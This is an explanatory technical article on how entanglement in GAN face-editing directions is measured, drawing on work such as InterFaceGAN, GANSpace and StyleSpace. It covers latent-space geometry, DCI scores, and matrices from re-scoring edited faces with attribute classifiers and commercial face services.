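# Measuring entanglement in GAN editing directions with face recognition and attribute classifiers

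## What an editing direction is and how it becomes entangled

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of neural networks that learn from a collection of photographs how to produce new images of the same kind. The generator turns a list of random numbers into an image. The discriminator receives a mixture of real photographs and generated images and classifies each as real or generated. Training adjusts the two networks against each other until the discriminator can hardly distinguish generated images from real ones. After training, only the generator is needed to produce new images, such as faces of people who do not exist.

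The list of numbers that a GAN turns into an image is called the latent code. *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Karras, Laine and Aila, 2018) introduced StyleGAN, and most research on face editing uses some version of it. StyleGAN takes a code of 512 numbers and returns a face 1,024 pixels square. The same code always gives the same face, apart from details such as the exact placement of hairs. Nobody assigns meanings to the 512 numbers, so none of them is set aside for age or eyeglasses. Editing is possible because nearby codes give similar faces, and moving the code steadily in one direction often changes something a person can name.

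GANs are no longer the leading technology for editing images. *Why retrieve when you can edit* (Radu, Song and colleagues, 2026) calls text-to-image diffusion models, which build an image by removing noise over many steps, the de facto tools for image editing. The survey *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) still prefers GANs where one-step speed and fine control through the latent code matter most. *AttDiff-GAN* (Huang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports that editing directions in diffusion models are also coupled across attributes, so the move to diffusion has not removed entanglement.

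### One edit, step by step

An edit adds a vector to the latent code:

z' = z + αd

Here z is the code of the original face, d is the direction, and α is the edit strength. If d has length 1, α is the distance moved. The generator produces one image from z and another from z', and the difference between the two images is the effect of the edit. A negative α reverses the edit, so a direction that adds glasses can also remove them.

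*GANravel* (Evirgen and Chen, 2023) gives an example in which an editor takes a face without glasses and applies a direction meant to add them. The glasses appear, but the person also gets older and the mouth closes. Glasses are the target attribute, age and the mouth are non-target attributes, and the direction is entangled because it changes all of them together. Evirgen and Chen also call a direction entangled when it works only on some faces, such as one that adds glasses to older people but not to young people.

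Edit strength complicates any judgement of entanglement, because a direction can look clean at α = 1 and badly entangled at α = 6. Shen, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing*, found that when they pushed a gender edit far enough, the results stopped resembling the original person. Problems should be expected with long edits because the generator trains on codes drawn from a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, and fewer than one such code in a million lies more than 5 units out along any given direction of length 1. A long enough edit therefore gives the generator a code unlike almost any it was trained on.

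### Four places to make the edit

StyleGAN starts with a random code of 512 numbers in a space called Z. An eight-layer mapping network converts it into a second code of 512 numbers in a space called W. This second code controls all 18 layers of the network that draws the image.

Each of the 18 layers can also take its own code, which gives a point in W+, with 18 × 512 = 9,216 numbers. Each layer then converts its code into style values, one for each of its channels (the separate feature maps that the layer computes), and each value sets how much weight its channel gets. The space of all the style values is S, or StyleSpace. Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman (2020), in *StyleSpace Analysis*, count 9,088 style values in StyleGAN2, the successor model, of which 6,048 act on feature maps and 3,040 on the blocks that turn feature maps into colours.

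A direction can be defined in any of the four spaces, and the choice determines how much of the generator an edit affects. Moving along a direction in W shifts the input of every layer, while an edit in S can alter a single channel. An edit in W+ can be restricted to a few layers, which helps because different layers control different attributes. When Karras and colleagues copied the early layers' styles from one face to another, pose, face shape and eyeglasses transferred, while copying the late layers' styles transferred mainly the colour scheme.

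A real photograph has no latent code, so the editor must first search for one that reproduces it, a procedure called inversion. Wu and colleagues found that codes found in S reproduced photographs most faithfully but gave the least natural-looking edits, while the opposite held for codes found in W. Kirchner, Gudi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Controlled Face Manipulation and Synthesis for Data Augmentation* that inversion can also shift facial details before any edit is made. Any difference between an edited image and the original photograph can therefore include inversion error as well as the effect of the direction.

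### How researchers find directions

Six methods recur in the literature on measuring entanglement. Some depend on an attribute classifier, a network trained on labelled photographs to detect an attribute such as eyeglasses.

- InterFaceGAN, from Shen and colleagues and extended by Shen, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *InterFaceGAN*, is supervised: it fits a flat boundary between the codes of faces that a classifier scores high and low on an attribute, and takes the perpendicular as the direction.
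- GANSpace, from Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues (2020), in *GANSpace*, uses no labels: it computes principal components, the axes along which the codes vary most, and leaves a person to look at the results and name them.
- StyleFlow, from Abdal, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *StyleFlow*, replaces the straight line with a curved path that depends on the face, which it gets from an invertible network (a normalizing flow) conditioned on attribute values.
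- StyleSpace channels are single style values in S, which Wu and colleagues pick out by looking for the channels where 10 to 30 example images deviate most consistently from the average.
- GANzilla, from Evirgen and Chen (2022), in *GANzilla*, samples many random directions and groups them by their effect, and the user narrows the groups down over several rounds.
- GANravel, by the same two researchers, starts from example images that the user picks, and lets the user reweight the examples or paint over regions of the face that the edit should keep or leave alone.

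(The *GANravel* paper lists StyleFlow as unsupervised. That is misleading, because StyleFlow's attribute values come from an attribute function, typically a classifier.)

### Where the entanglement comes from

When an edit that adds glasses also makes the face look older, the cause may lie in the training photographs, the method used to find the direction, or the generator. These causes are hard to separate in practice, partly because the photographs usually have their effect through the method or the generator.

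The training photographs are the easiest source of entanglement to examine. Shen and colleagues generated 500,000 faces with Progressive GAN, StyleGAN's predecessor, and scored each one with a classifier. Gender and eyeglasses had a correlation of 0.47, age and gender 0.42, and age and eyeglasses 0.35. Pose and smile had almost no correlation with other attributes. The later *InterFaceGAN* paper scored the real training photographs in the same way and got very similar figures, so the generator had apparently reproduced correlations in its training set, where older men wear glasses more often. (The same classifier scored both sets, so any bias in the classifier would show up in both.) These correlations vary between training sets. Smile and gender were uncorrelated in CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity portraits, but correlated in FFHQ, a collection of 70,000 faces from the photo site Flickr.

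Editing directions for subjects other than faces can be entangled too. Härkönen and colleagues found that making a car sportier also put it on an open road, while making it more of a family car moved it to woods or city streets, plausibly because marketing photographs show cars in those settings. They also found that rotating a dog's head often opened its mouth.

But a correlation in the photographs entangles an editing direction only if something makes it a property of the direction. A generator could produce young people in glasses at the low rate found in the photographs and still have a glasses direction that changes only the glasses.

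An unbalanced sample can entangle an editing direction even when the generator keeps the attributes separate. Suppose an editor finds a glasses direction by averaging the codes of ten faces with glasses and subtracting the average for ten faces without, and that eight of the people with glasses are old but only three of those without are. If each attribute contributes its own fixed amount to the code, the difference contains the whole glasses contribution plus 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 of the age contribution. Adding the full difference to the code of a young face without glasses therefore gives it glasses and also moves it halfway to old age.

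We can test this diagnosis by rebalancing the sample and checking whether the side effect goes away. In the *GANravel* example, Evirgen and Chen give more weight to the young people with glasses, and the new direction adds glasses without ageing the face, although the mouth still closes. Kirchner and colleagues address the same problem with facial expressions in a diffusion-based generator. The muscle movements that make up an expression tend to occur together, so a direction fitted to one movement also includes the others unless the fit accounts for them.

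Directions found without labels can also be entangled. Principal components follow whatever varies most, which may involve several attributes at once. The second component in StyleGAN2's W space, for example, both turns the head and changes gender. When Härkönen and colleagues applied it to only the first three layers, a fairly pure head rotation remained, so at least some of the entanglement came from applying the direction to every layer.

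A better search for directions may not be enough, because the generator itself can have entanglement built in. Karras and colleagues argue that some entanglement is unavoidable in Z. The codes in Z follow a fixed distribution, and every combination of attributes has to appear about as often as it does in the training photographs. Suppose the training set contains women with long and short hair but only short-haired men. No region of Z can then produce long-haired men, since the discriminator would learn to detect them, and the regions for the other combinations bend to fill the space. A straight line from a short-haired man toward longer hair can therefore only lead to women.

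W is under no such constraint, because the mapping network can distribute codes there freely, and Karras and colleagues argue that training pushes it to undo much of the bending. But it does not undo all of it. Shen and colleagues found an age direction in W that added glasses as it aged people, even though it was almost perpendicular to the eyeglasses direction. The standard fix is to subtract the part of the age direction that points towards glasses, but here that part was almost zero. They attribute the added glasses to StyleGAN having learned age and glasses as one coupled style. That may be right, but the fit alone could have produced the same result if the old faces used to fit the age direction wore glasses more often than the young ones.

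Failed edits are better evidence that the problem lies in the generator. Härkönen and colleagues describe "disallowed combinations", attributes that the model does not apply to certain faces. Their wrinkles edit aged adults but had no significant effect on a child, and their lipstick and makeup edits did little or nothing to male faces. Their "masculine" and "adult" edits combined freely except when the result should have been a masculine child. Reweighting a sample is unlikely to help if the generator cannot make the intended image, though another direction might succeed where these edits failed.

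The evidence often does not establish which cause is responsible. *Training-Free Disentangled Text-Guided Image Editing via Sparse Latent Constraints* (2025) describes an attempt to give a man bangs with a text-driven editor for StyleGAN2. The edit also disturbed the layers that govern gender, facial structure and makeup, and the paper points to a strong bias towards women in the data for that hairstyle. Such a bias could have acted through the editor, the generator, or both.

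### Why other networks have to do the measuring

So far, "the face got older" has been a judgment made by eye. Measuring the change requires the face's age before and after the edit, but a generated face comes with no record of its age or any other attribute. Artificial datasets made for studying disentanglement avoid this problem because their makers choose and record every factor (shape, size, position). Photographs have no such record, which Wu and colleagues give as their reason for relying on classifiers. Researchers therefore have to measure these changes with other networks, and the literature mostly uses two kinds.

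Attribute classifiers are the first kind. They are usually trained on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs with 40 yes-or-no labels each, such as gray hair, smiling and lipstick. A classifier's raw output is called the logit and can be any real number. The sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^−logit), converts it into a probability between 0 and 1. When the probability is already close to 0 or 1, even a large change in the logit barely changes it. For example, raising the logit from 4 to 8 raises the probability only from 0.982 to 0.9997. Wu and colleagues therefore use the logit to measure how far an edit has moved an attribute.

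The other kind, a face recognition network, gives each image an embedding, a vector designed to be more similar for two photographs of the same person than for photographs of different people. The usual way to compare two embeddings u and v is cosine similarity, u·v / (|u||v|), which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. (The same formula compares two editing directions.) If adding glasses barely changes the embedding, the face is still close to the original person by the network's measure.

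Attribute classifiers measure only the attributes they were trained on, so a change in the shape of the nose goes unrecorded if nobody labelled noses. A face recognition embedding may respond to the nose, but comparing embeddings gives one number for the whole face, which does not show what changed. Both kinds of network also learned from photographs of people, which contain the same sort of correlations that entangled the directions. If glasses appeared mostly on older faces in a classifier's training data, adding glasses may raise its age score, and the direction would then look entangled with age even if the face had not aged.

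## Evidence from the geometry of the latent space

Researchers can look for entanglement without editing images by comparing the editing directions in latent space. If the age direction points partly along the glasses direction, moving along it should add glasses, and a smaller angle between the two should mean a stronger effect. This approach still needs attribute classifiers to find the directions, but the classifiers score ordinary generated faces rather than pairs of faces from before and after an edit.

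### How InterFaceGAN finds a direction

Most of this work builds on InterFaceGAN, for which Shen and colleagues used the following procedure:

1. Draw 500,000 random codes and generate a face from each.
2. Score every face for smile, age, gender and eyeglasses with a network trained on CelebA. The same network locates five facial landmarks, which give the head pose.
3. For each attribute, keep the 10,000 highest-scoring and the 10,000 lowest-scoring faces.
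4. Train a linear classifier (a support vector machine) to separate the codes of the two groups with a flat boundary. It receives only the codes and never the images.
5. Take the vector of length 1 perpendicular to the boundary as the direction, n.

Shen and colleagues held back 3,000 faces from each group to test the boundaries. For Progressive GAN, every boundary classified over 95% of these faces correctly, but the minimum accuracy fell to 75% on the 480,000 faces that step 3 had left out. Wrong labels may explain some of that drop, since the left-out faces are the ambiguous ones. Still, the 95% figure applies only to extreme faces, which are a minority of the faces anyone would want to edit.

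### Why perpendicular directions should be independent

InterFaceGAN assumes that an attribute's score rises at a constant rate as the code moves away from the boundary:

s = λnᵀz

Here nᵀz is the signed distance of the code z from the boundary, and λ is the rate. For several attributes at once, this becomes

s = ΛNᵀz

where the columns of N are the directions and Λ is a diagonal matrix of the rates. Codes in Z have mean zero, and their covariance is the identity matrix: every coordinate has variance 1 and no two are correlated. The covariance of the scores is therefore

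Cov(s) = ΛNᵀNΛ

The covariance between the scores for attributes i and j is λᵢλⱼnᵢᵀnⱼ. Dividing it by the two standard deviations, λᵢ and λⱼ, gives their correlation across random faces, nᵢᵀnⱼ, which is also the cosine of the angle between the two directions. The correlation is zero only when the directions are perpendicular, and for Gaussian scores zero correlation means independence.

The same cosine determines how much editing one attribute changes the score of another. Moving a distance α along nᵢ changes score j by αλⱼnᵢᵀnⱼ, which is again zero only when the two directions are perpendicular.

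Under the model, the cosines should resemble the correlations between attributes, and Shen and colleagues found that they did in Progressive GAN. The correlation between gender and eyeglasses was 0.47, which would correspond to an angle of about 62 degrees.

If two directions are not perpendicular, the model also supplies a remedy. To change attribute 1 and leave attribute 2 alone, replace n₁ with

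n₁ − (n₁ᵀn₂)n₂

This operation, called projection, removes the part of n₁ that lies along n₂. Suppose the age direction is n₁ = (0.6, 0.8) and the glasses direction is n₂ = (1, 0). Their cosine is 0.6, so each unit step along n₁ also raises the glasses score by 0.6λ₂. The projected direction is (0.6, 0.8) − 0.6 × (1, 0) = (0, 0.8), or (0, 1) after rescaling to length 1. Moving along it leaves the glasses score unchanged, but age rises 0.8 times as fast as before, so the edit must be 1.25 times as long to produce the same ageing. At a cosine of 0.9, it would need to be 2.3 times as long, and generators perform worst on long edits.

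In Progressive GAN, ageing a face also tended to make it male, and projecting the gender direction out of the age direction largely stopped this. Shen and colleagues also added glasses while holding age and gender fixed, by subtracting from the glasses direction its projection onto the plane spanned by the age and gender directions.

### Where the angle fails

Almost all the directions that Shen and colleagues found in StyleGAN's W space were already perpendicular, so projection could not stop the age direction from adding glasses. Projection did separate age from glasses in StyleGAN's Z space. Han, Yang and Fu (2021), in *Disentangled Face Attribute Editing via Instance-Aware Latent Space Search*, also show glasses appearing on an ageing face after projection had made the two directions perpendicular. They suggest that this happens because older people in the training photographs wear glasses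 more often, and because a single fixed direction per attribute cannot capture how the attributes are arranged.

The derivation may fail in its assumption about how the codes are distributed. W is not Gaussian, and its coordinates can be correlated, so the covariance of the scores becomes ΛNᵀΣNΛ, where Σ is the covariance of the codes. Perpendicular directions can then have correlated scores. This would explain why the cosines in W no longer matched the correlations in the photographs, but it cannot by itself explain the glasses result. If the glasses score were linear, moving perpendicular to its direction would leave it unchanged however the codes were distributed.

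That leaves two suspects: the score is not linear, or the fitted direction is not the true one.

A made-up example shows how much damage a non-linear score can do. Let a and g be two independent coordinates with variance 1, for age and glasses, and let the glasses score be

g + 3 × max(0, a − 2)

Age has no effect on the glasses score until a exceeds 2, which happens for about 2% of faces. A least-squares linear fit to random codes gives weights of 1 to g and only 0.07 to a, so the fitted glasses direction is almost perpendicular to the age direction. An edit that ages a face from a = 0 to a = 2 would show no entanglement. Aging it from a = 0 to a = 4 raises the glasses score by 6, but the linear fit predicts a rise of only 0.27.

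StyleGAN's behaviour in W fits this pattern reasonably well. Shen and colleagues say that their method may fail on long edits because of its linear assumption. The side effects were also unequal. Ageing a face raised its glasses score by 0.20, while adding glasses raised its age score by only 0.09. Different rates λ could make the two side effects unequal, but with a cosine near zero, both should be near zero.

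Han and colleagues provide a more direct test. For each face, they computed the direction in which that face's own classifier score rises fastest, and they recomputed it after every small step of the edit. They then plotted the share of faces whose target attribute had changed as intended against the share whose other attribute had stayed the same, and took the area under the curve (1 is perfect). Fixed directions with ordinary projection averaged 0.866 over all pairs of attributes. Keeping the fixed direction for the target, but projecting out the face's own direction for the attribute to be preserved, raised this to 0.900. The best mixture they tried reached 0.903. So nearly all of the gain came from letting the preserved attribute's direction vary from face to face, which should not matter if one direction were correct everywhere. (Classifiers trained on CelebA both steered these edits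 and graded them, though Han and colleagues used different networks for the two jobs.)

An unbalanced sample can also make the fitted direction wrong. Among random faces from Progressive GAN, most people with glasses are old men and most people without them are young women. Doubinsky, Audebert and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Attribute Balanced Sampling for Disentangled GAN Controls*, removed this imbalance by sorting generated faces into the 16 combinations of glasses, gender, smile and age and drawing about equally from each until they had 1,000 faces. For each attribute, they used the difference between the average codes with and without it as the direction. In Progressive GAN, this reduced the side effects slightly more than projection did. The new directions were also nearly perpendicular, although the method doesn't require that. The angle between two InterFaceGAN directions therefore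 depends partly on which faces were used to fit them, and a large cosine is not good evidence that the generator itself entangles the two attributes.

Balancing had much less effect in W, where the age direction's effect on the glasses score fell only from 0.11 to 0.09. An unbalanced sample was probably not the main reason age and glasses change together there. The results in W show that perpendicular directions are not sufficient for independent control, though they may be necessary, as Doubinsky and colleagues suggest.

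### Scoring a whole space

Latent codes can also be used to rate every coordinate of a space at once. Eastwood and Williams (2018) proposed three scores for this, known together as DCI, in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*. They intended the scores for artificial images with known factors. For each factor, they train a model to predict it from the code and record how important each coordinate is to the prediction.

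- **Disentanglement** is high when each coordinate matters for only one factor. Let Pᵢⱼ be the share of coordinate i's total importance that belongs to factor j, and let K be the number of factors. The coordinate's score is 1 + Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ log_K Pᵢⱼ, which is 1 if a single factor has the whole share and 0 if all K have equal shares. The overall score is an average that gives important coordinates more weight.
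- **Completeness** is high when each factor depends on only one coordinate. The calculation is the same, with the roles of coordinates and factors exchanged.
- **Informativeness** measures how accurately the code predicts the factors.

Wu and colleagues applied DCI to StyleGAN2, using classifier scores in place of known factors. They generated 500,000 faces and scored them with 40 classifiers, then kept the 31 attributes that were neither too rare nor too common. Like Shen and colleagues, they used only the extremes, in this case the top and bottom 2% of faces for each attribute. They trained the prediction models on half of these faces and tested them on the rest.

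| Space | Disentanglement | Completeness | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| W | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.97 |
| S | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.99 |

S also scored higher than W+ on disentanglement in a separate run, 0.63 against 0.54. That run used 25 attributes, and its faces were somewhat less natural because Wu and colleagues made each W+ code by joining 18 unrelated W codes. The score for S fell from 0.75 to 0.63 between the two runs, so the scores depend on the images and the attribute list as well as on the space.

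The ranking is a good reason to look for editing controls in S, as Wu and colleagues went on to do, but it does not show that any particular direction is disentangled. A coordinate whose importance is split equally between glasses and age, with none on the other 29 attributes, is clearly entangled. Yet its disentanglement score is 1 − log₃₁2 = 0.80, higher than the average for S. A coordinate with 70% of its importance on glasses and 1% on each of the other 30 attributes scores only 0.52, though many editors would prefer it. *How to Not Measure Disentanglement* (2019) makes a similar objection to the formula, giving an example of a representation that meets the paper's own standard of disentanglement but scores just 0.6.

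DCI also rates individual coordinates, while most editing directions combine many. *DCI-ES* (Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues, 2022) describes the extreme case of a code that mixes all the factors evenly into every coordinate. Its disentanglement score is 0 in theory, and was between 0.11 and 0.17 on photographs of a robot arm. But a linear model can recover every factor from this code perfectly, so such a space would have a clean direction for every factor despite its low score.

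This matters most for Z, whose distribution looks the same from every angle. One could rotate all the codes, undo the rotation in the first layer of the mapping network, and get the same faces. Eastwood and Williams warn that disentanglement and completeness stop being valid when the factors have this symmetry, because both scores then depend on an arbitrary rotation. Z's low disentanglement score is therefore weak evidence that it lacks clean directions. Its low informativeness is harder to dismiss, since rotation removes no information.

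The disentanglement score also depends on the prediction model. On the robot-arm photographs, Eastwood and colleagues gave raw pixels a score of 0.22 with a small neural network and 0.84 with a random forest. Other disentanglement metrics do not resolve this problem, because their results often conflict. The review *Measuring Disentanglement* (2020) describes a large comparison in which five of six metrics correlated on a simple set of drawn shapes but only mildly on more realistic images.

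DCI scores a coordinate by which attributes it helps to predict, and these can differ from the attributes that change when the coordinate is edited. A coordinate that controls only glasses can still help to predict age, because people with glasses tend to be older. Its disentanglement score may then fall even though changing it would not make a face look older. Finding out what a coordinate does requires changing it and examining the new face.

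### Smoothness scores

Some measures of a latent space need no attribute labels. The best known is perceptual path length, which Karras and colleagues introduced with StyleGAN. To compute it, one picks two random codes and two points very close together on the path between them, then generates an image from each point. A network trained on image recognition measures how different the two images look. The score is this difference divided by the square of the step size, averaged over many pairs of codes. Lower is better, because a high score means that small steps cause large visible changes, as when something absent from both ends of a path appears in the middle.

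Such abrupt changes can indicate that the latent space is badly warped, but smoothness and entanglement are different properties. A direction that gradually ages a face while adding glasses may be very smooth. Even a generator that returned the same image for every latent code would get a perfect score of 0.

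## Evidence from re-scoring edited faces with attribute classifiers

You can measure what an editing direction does directly by editing some faces with it and running the attribute classifiers on the results. Shen and colleagues call this re-scoring. The classifiers score the edited images, so re-scoring, unlike the angle test, does not assume that scores rise linearly or that latent codes are Gaussian.

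### The procedure

1. Draw n random codes and generate a face from each.
2. Score every face on every attribute.
3. Move all the codes the same distance along one direction and generate the faces again.
4. Score the edited faces on every attribute.
5. For each attribute, subtract the score before the edit from the score after it, and average over the n faces.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for the other directions.

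For direction dⱼ and attribute k, the average change is

Δₖ = (1/n) Σᵢ [Fₖ(G(zᵢ + αdⱼ)) − Fₖ(G(zᵢ))]

where G is the generator and Fₖ is the classifier's score for attribute k. (Doubinsky and colleagues print the subtraction the other way round, which would make every successful edit negative, but the signs in their tables follow the order given here.)

The averages form a matrix with one row for each edited attribute and one column for each scored attribute. The diagonal cells hold the target effects, and the other cells hold side effects. A perfectly disentangled set of directions would have large numbers on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

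The average change in an attribute score can be zero even when the edit changes the score on every face. For example, an edit might raise the age score by 0.3 on half the faces and lower it by 0.3 on the other half.

CLIP, a network that rates how well an image matches a written description, can do the scoring in place of a classifier trained on labelled faces. *Zero-shot Model Diagnosis* (2023) uses it to fill a similar matrix from 1,000 images. Adding an attribute then requires only a description of it.

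### InterFaceGAN's matrices

Shen and colleagues edited five attributes in 2,000 faces from Progressive GAN and re-scored the edited faces. They did the same for StyleGAN's Z and W spaces. The table gives their results for age, gender and glasses, the three attributes that were correlated in Progressive GAN's training photographs. Positive numbers mean the faces scored as older, more male or more likely to be wearing glasses.

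| Generator and space | Edited attribute | Change in age | Change in gender | Change in glasses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive GAN | Age | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.08 |
| | Gender | 0.20 | 0.59 | 0.08 |
| | Glasses | 0.19 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| StyleGAN, Z | Age | 0.56 | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| | Gender | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.13 |
| | Glasses | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| StyleGAN, W | Age | 0.54 | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| | Gender | 0.01 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
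| | Glasses | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.41 |

In Progressive GAN, the glasses direction shifted the gender score toward male by more than it raised the glasses score.

Edits in W were as effective on average as edits in Z, but their side effects were about a quarter as large. The three target effects averaged 0.47 in both spaces, while the six side effects averaged 0.07 in W and 0.25 in Z.

Re-scoring can also show which StyleGAN layers an edit depends on. When Shen and colleagues applied the pose direction to all 18 layers, the pose score rose by 0.51. Applying it to only the first two raised the score by 0.42. Those two layers contributed almost nothing to the smile edit, which came mainly from the next four.

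### Why the side effects are unequal

In Progressive GAN, adding glasses raised the age score by 0.19, but ageing a face raised the glasses score by only 0.08. The angle between two directions is the same whichever one is edited, so comparing angles could not have revealed this difference.

The most likely explanation is that glasses are rare. Most of the people Progressive GAN generates with glasses are old, so editing a face to add glasses also makes it look older. But most of the old people it generates probably don't wear glasses, so making a face look older doesn't necessarily add them.

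InterFaceGAN's linear model supports this explanation. In that model, each side effect equals the target effect in the same column (the diagonal cell) multiplied by the cosine between the two directions. Dividing the side effect by the target effect should therefore leave only the cosine.

For age and glasses, this gives 0.19 / 0.50 = 0.38 and 0.08 / 0.24 = 0.33. The ratios are nearly equal and close to the 0.35 correlation between age and glasses in Progressive GAN's faces. Most of the asymmetry therefore comes from the glasses score responding weakly to every edit, including the one meant to add glasses.

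The same correction works less well for gender and glasses. Division changes the raw side effects from 0.37 and 0.08 to 0.63 and 0.33. A threshold could explain the remaining gap. If most faces start far from having glasses, a small push in that direction will leave most of them without glasses.

In W the asymmetry is reversed, and dividing by the diagonal cells widens it from 0.20 versus 0.09 to 0.49 versus 0.17, so the response rates cannot be the cause. In StyleGAN's Z space, the two side effects are nearly equal, at 0.32 and 0.37. Adding glasses therefore does not always age people more than ageing adds glasses. The side effects of ageing a face depend on the generator and space, and are listed in the age row of the matrix for each.

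### Balanced samples and the ratio of side effects to target effects

Doubinsky and colleagues used re-scoring to test the editing directions they derived from balanced samples. The main practical difficulty was that some combinations of attributes were rare. They generated a million faces with Progressive GAN and 500,000 with StyleGAN, then discarded those that the classifier scored with less than 90% confidence. To build a balanced sample, they repeatedly picked one of the 16 attribute combinations at random and drew an unused face from it, skipping any combination that had no faces left.

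They re-scored 2,000 faces and averaged the results over five repetitions of the experiment. For the glasses direction in Progressive GAN, they found the following (their age score measures youth, so a negative number means that the face got older):

| How they found the direction | Glasses | Gender | Smile | Age | Mean side effect | Mean side effect ÷ target effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
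| InterFaceGAN | 0.39 | 0.34 | −0.06 | −0.29 | 0.23 | 0.59 |
| InterFaceGAN with projection | 0.27 | 0.10 | −0.02 | −0.10 | 0.07 | 0.27 |
| Balanced sample | 0.32 | 0.07 | −0.05 | −0.07 | 0.06 | 0.20 |

The mean side effect ignores signs. For InterFaceGAN, it is (0.34 + 0.06 + 0.29) / 3 = 0.23.

Choosing a direction requires both its target effect and its side effect. Plain InterFaceGAN would rank first on target effect alone, even though its glasses direction changes gender almost as much as it changes glasses. A direction that changes nothing would have the smallest side effect. Dividing the side effect by the target effect gives the amount of unwanted change per unit of wanted change. If both effects grow in proportion to the edit strength, this ratio is the same at any strength.

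The glasses row shows why side effects should be measured relative to the target effect. Projection and balancing have almost the same side effects, 0.07 and 0.06, but the balanced direction adds glasses more effectively, so its ratio of side effect to target effect is about a quarter lower. In W, balancing raised the target effect of the glasses direction from 0.51 to 0.63 but left its mean side effect at 0.07, so the side effects alone would show no improvement.

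Balancing's slight advantage over projection in Progressive GAN holds for glasses and smile, but projection has the lower ratio for gender and age. Averaging the ratio over all four directions gives:

| Generator and space | InterFaceGAN | InterFaceGAN with projection | Balanced sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive GAN | 0.47 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| StyleGAN, Z | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| StyleGAN, W | 0.32 | not reported | 0.23 |

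Balancing and projection tie in Progressive GAN, and balancing has a clear advantage only in StyleGAN's Z space. Projection is also useful when there are no labels to balance. Kirchner and colleagues use it to remove nuisance attributes such as eyeglasses from their directions when those attributes are unlabeled.

Increasing the sample from 1,000 to 10,000 faces made the balanced directions more entangled, because there were too few faces with rare attribute combinations to keep the larger sample balanced. Allowing the same rare face to appear more than once reduced the problem.

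How a direction is fitted also affects entanglement. Doubinsky and colleagues fitted linear classifiers to balanced samples and found that stronger regularisation, which widens the margin around the boundary, reduced entanglement with almost no loss of effect on the target attribute. At the extreme of regularisation, the direction becomes the difference between the average codes of the two groups, and this direction performed best.

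These ratios are hard to compare across papers. Shen and colleagues found that Progressive GAN's glasses direction changed gender 1.5 times as much as it changed glasses. Doubinsky and colleagues used the same method on the same type of generator and found a ratio of 0.9. Doubinsky's group had trained their own classifier and used a different number of faces, so the difference may not come from the generator.

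The mean side effect also depends on which attributes are averaged. Adding ten attributes that the glasses direction doesn't affect would reduce InterFaceGAN's mean side effect from 0.23 to 0.05, even though the images would be the same.

### A matrix from a commercial face service

Shen et al. and Doubinsky et al. each used the same classifier to find directions and to score the edits, so an error in the classifier could affect both steps. *Tensor Component Analysis for Interpreting The Latent Space of GANs* (Oldfield, Georgopoulos et al., 2021) avoided this overlap by finding directions without labels and scoring the edits with Microsoft Azure's face service.

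Their method finds separate components for the channels, height and width of the generator's feature maps. The channel components mostly change style, such as hair colour, while the height and width components include the main changes in geometry. They picked one direction each from these components by eye for hair colour, pitch (tilting the head up or down) and yaw (turning it left or right).

Oldfield and colleagues edited 100 random faces along each direction and recorded the average absolute change in each score. The table compares their directions with those from GANSpace, which does not separate channels, height and width.

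| Method | Edited attribute | Change in hair colour score | Change in pitch (degrees) | Change in yaw (degrees) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor components | Hair colour | 0.53 | 4.05 | 3.48 |
| | Pitch | 0.10 | 9.70 | 2.59 |
| | Yaw | 0.13 | 4.52 | 26.02 |
| GANSpace | Hair colour | 0.49 | 4.62 | 6.43 |
| | Pitch | 0.42 | 9.37 | 7.21 |
| | Yaw | 0.21 | 5.16 | 26.74 |

GANSpace's pitch direction changed hair colour almost as much as its hair colour direction did. The tensor method's pitch direction changed hair colour less than a quarter as much as GANSpace's did.

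Averaging absolute changes keeps opposite changes from cancelling out, but it also keeps random errors in the service's estimates from cancelling out. Some of the 4 or 5 degrees of pitch change in the hair colour and yaw rows may therefore be measurement noise, and there is no way to say how much without a test on images whose pitch had not changed.

The six side effects are measured in different units, such as degrees and hair colour scores, so Oldfield and colleagues normalise each column before averaging them. Their method averages 0.26, compared with 0.47 for GANSpace. SeFa, which derives directions from the generator's weights, averages 0.39, and an earlier unsupervised method by Voynov and Babenko averages 0.48.

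These figures match the result of dividing each column by its largest value. Dividing this way favors the Voynov and Babenko method, whose yaw direction changed pitch by 8.03 degrees, more than the 5.39 degrees produced by its pitch direction. The side effect is the largest value in the column, so it counts as 1. Dividing by the target effect instead would make it 1.49 and raise the method's overall score from 0.48 to 0.60.

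### Equal steps produce unequal edits

Doubinsky and colleagues moved every code by 0.2 in every direction and space. A typical Gaussian code with 512 numbers has a length of about 23, so they probably rescaled the codes first. The same distance can produce a much larger visible change along one direction than another. In W, a step of 0.2 along the InterFaceGAN directions raised the glasses score by 0.51 but the age score by only 0.20. The two rows of the matrix therefore describe edits of very different sizes, and comparing their side effects directly would favour the age direction.

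Even opposite edits of the same attribute can differ in how often they succeed at the same strength. In *GANalyzer*, Fard, Mahoor and colleagues (2023) edited 10,000 StyleGAN faces by giving extra weight to the average code of the people with the target attribute. At a weight of 2.5, a classifier labelled 94% of the women as men after the masculine edit, but only 66% of the men as women after the feminine edit. At a weight of 4, the figures were 99.6% and 97.1%. Comparing side effects at the lower weight would therefore have meant comparing an edit that nearly always worked with one that often failed.

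A fixed step also affects different faces differently. *Exploring Gradient-based Multi-directional Controls in GANs* (2022) reports that applying a glasses-removal edit to a face without glasses generally makes the person look younger. An average over random faces includes many such cases, where the edit can only add side effects. The paper's method stops each edit once the classifier's label for the target attribute changes.

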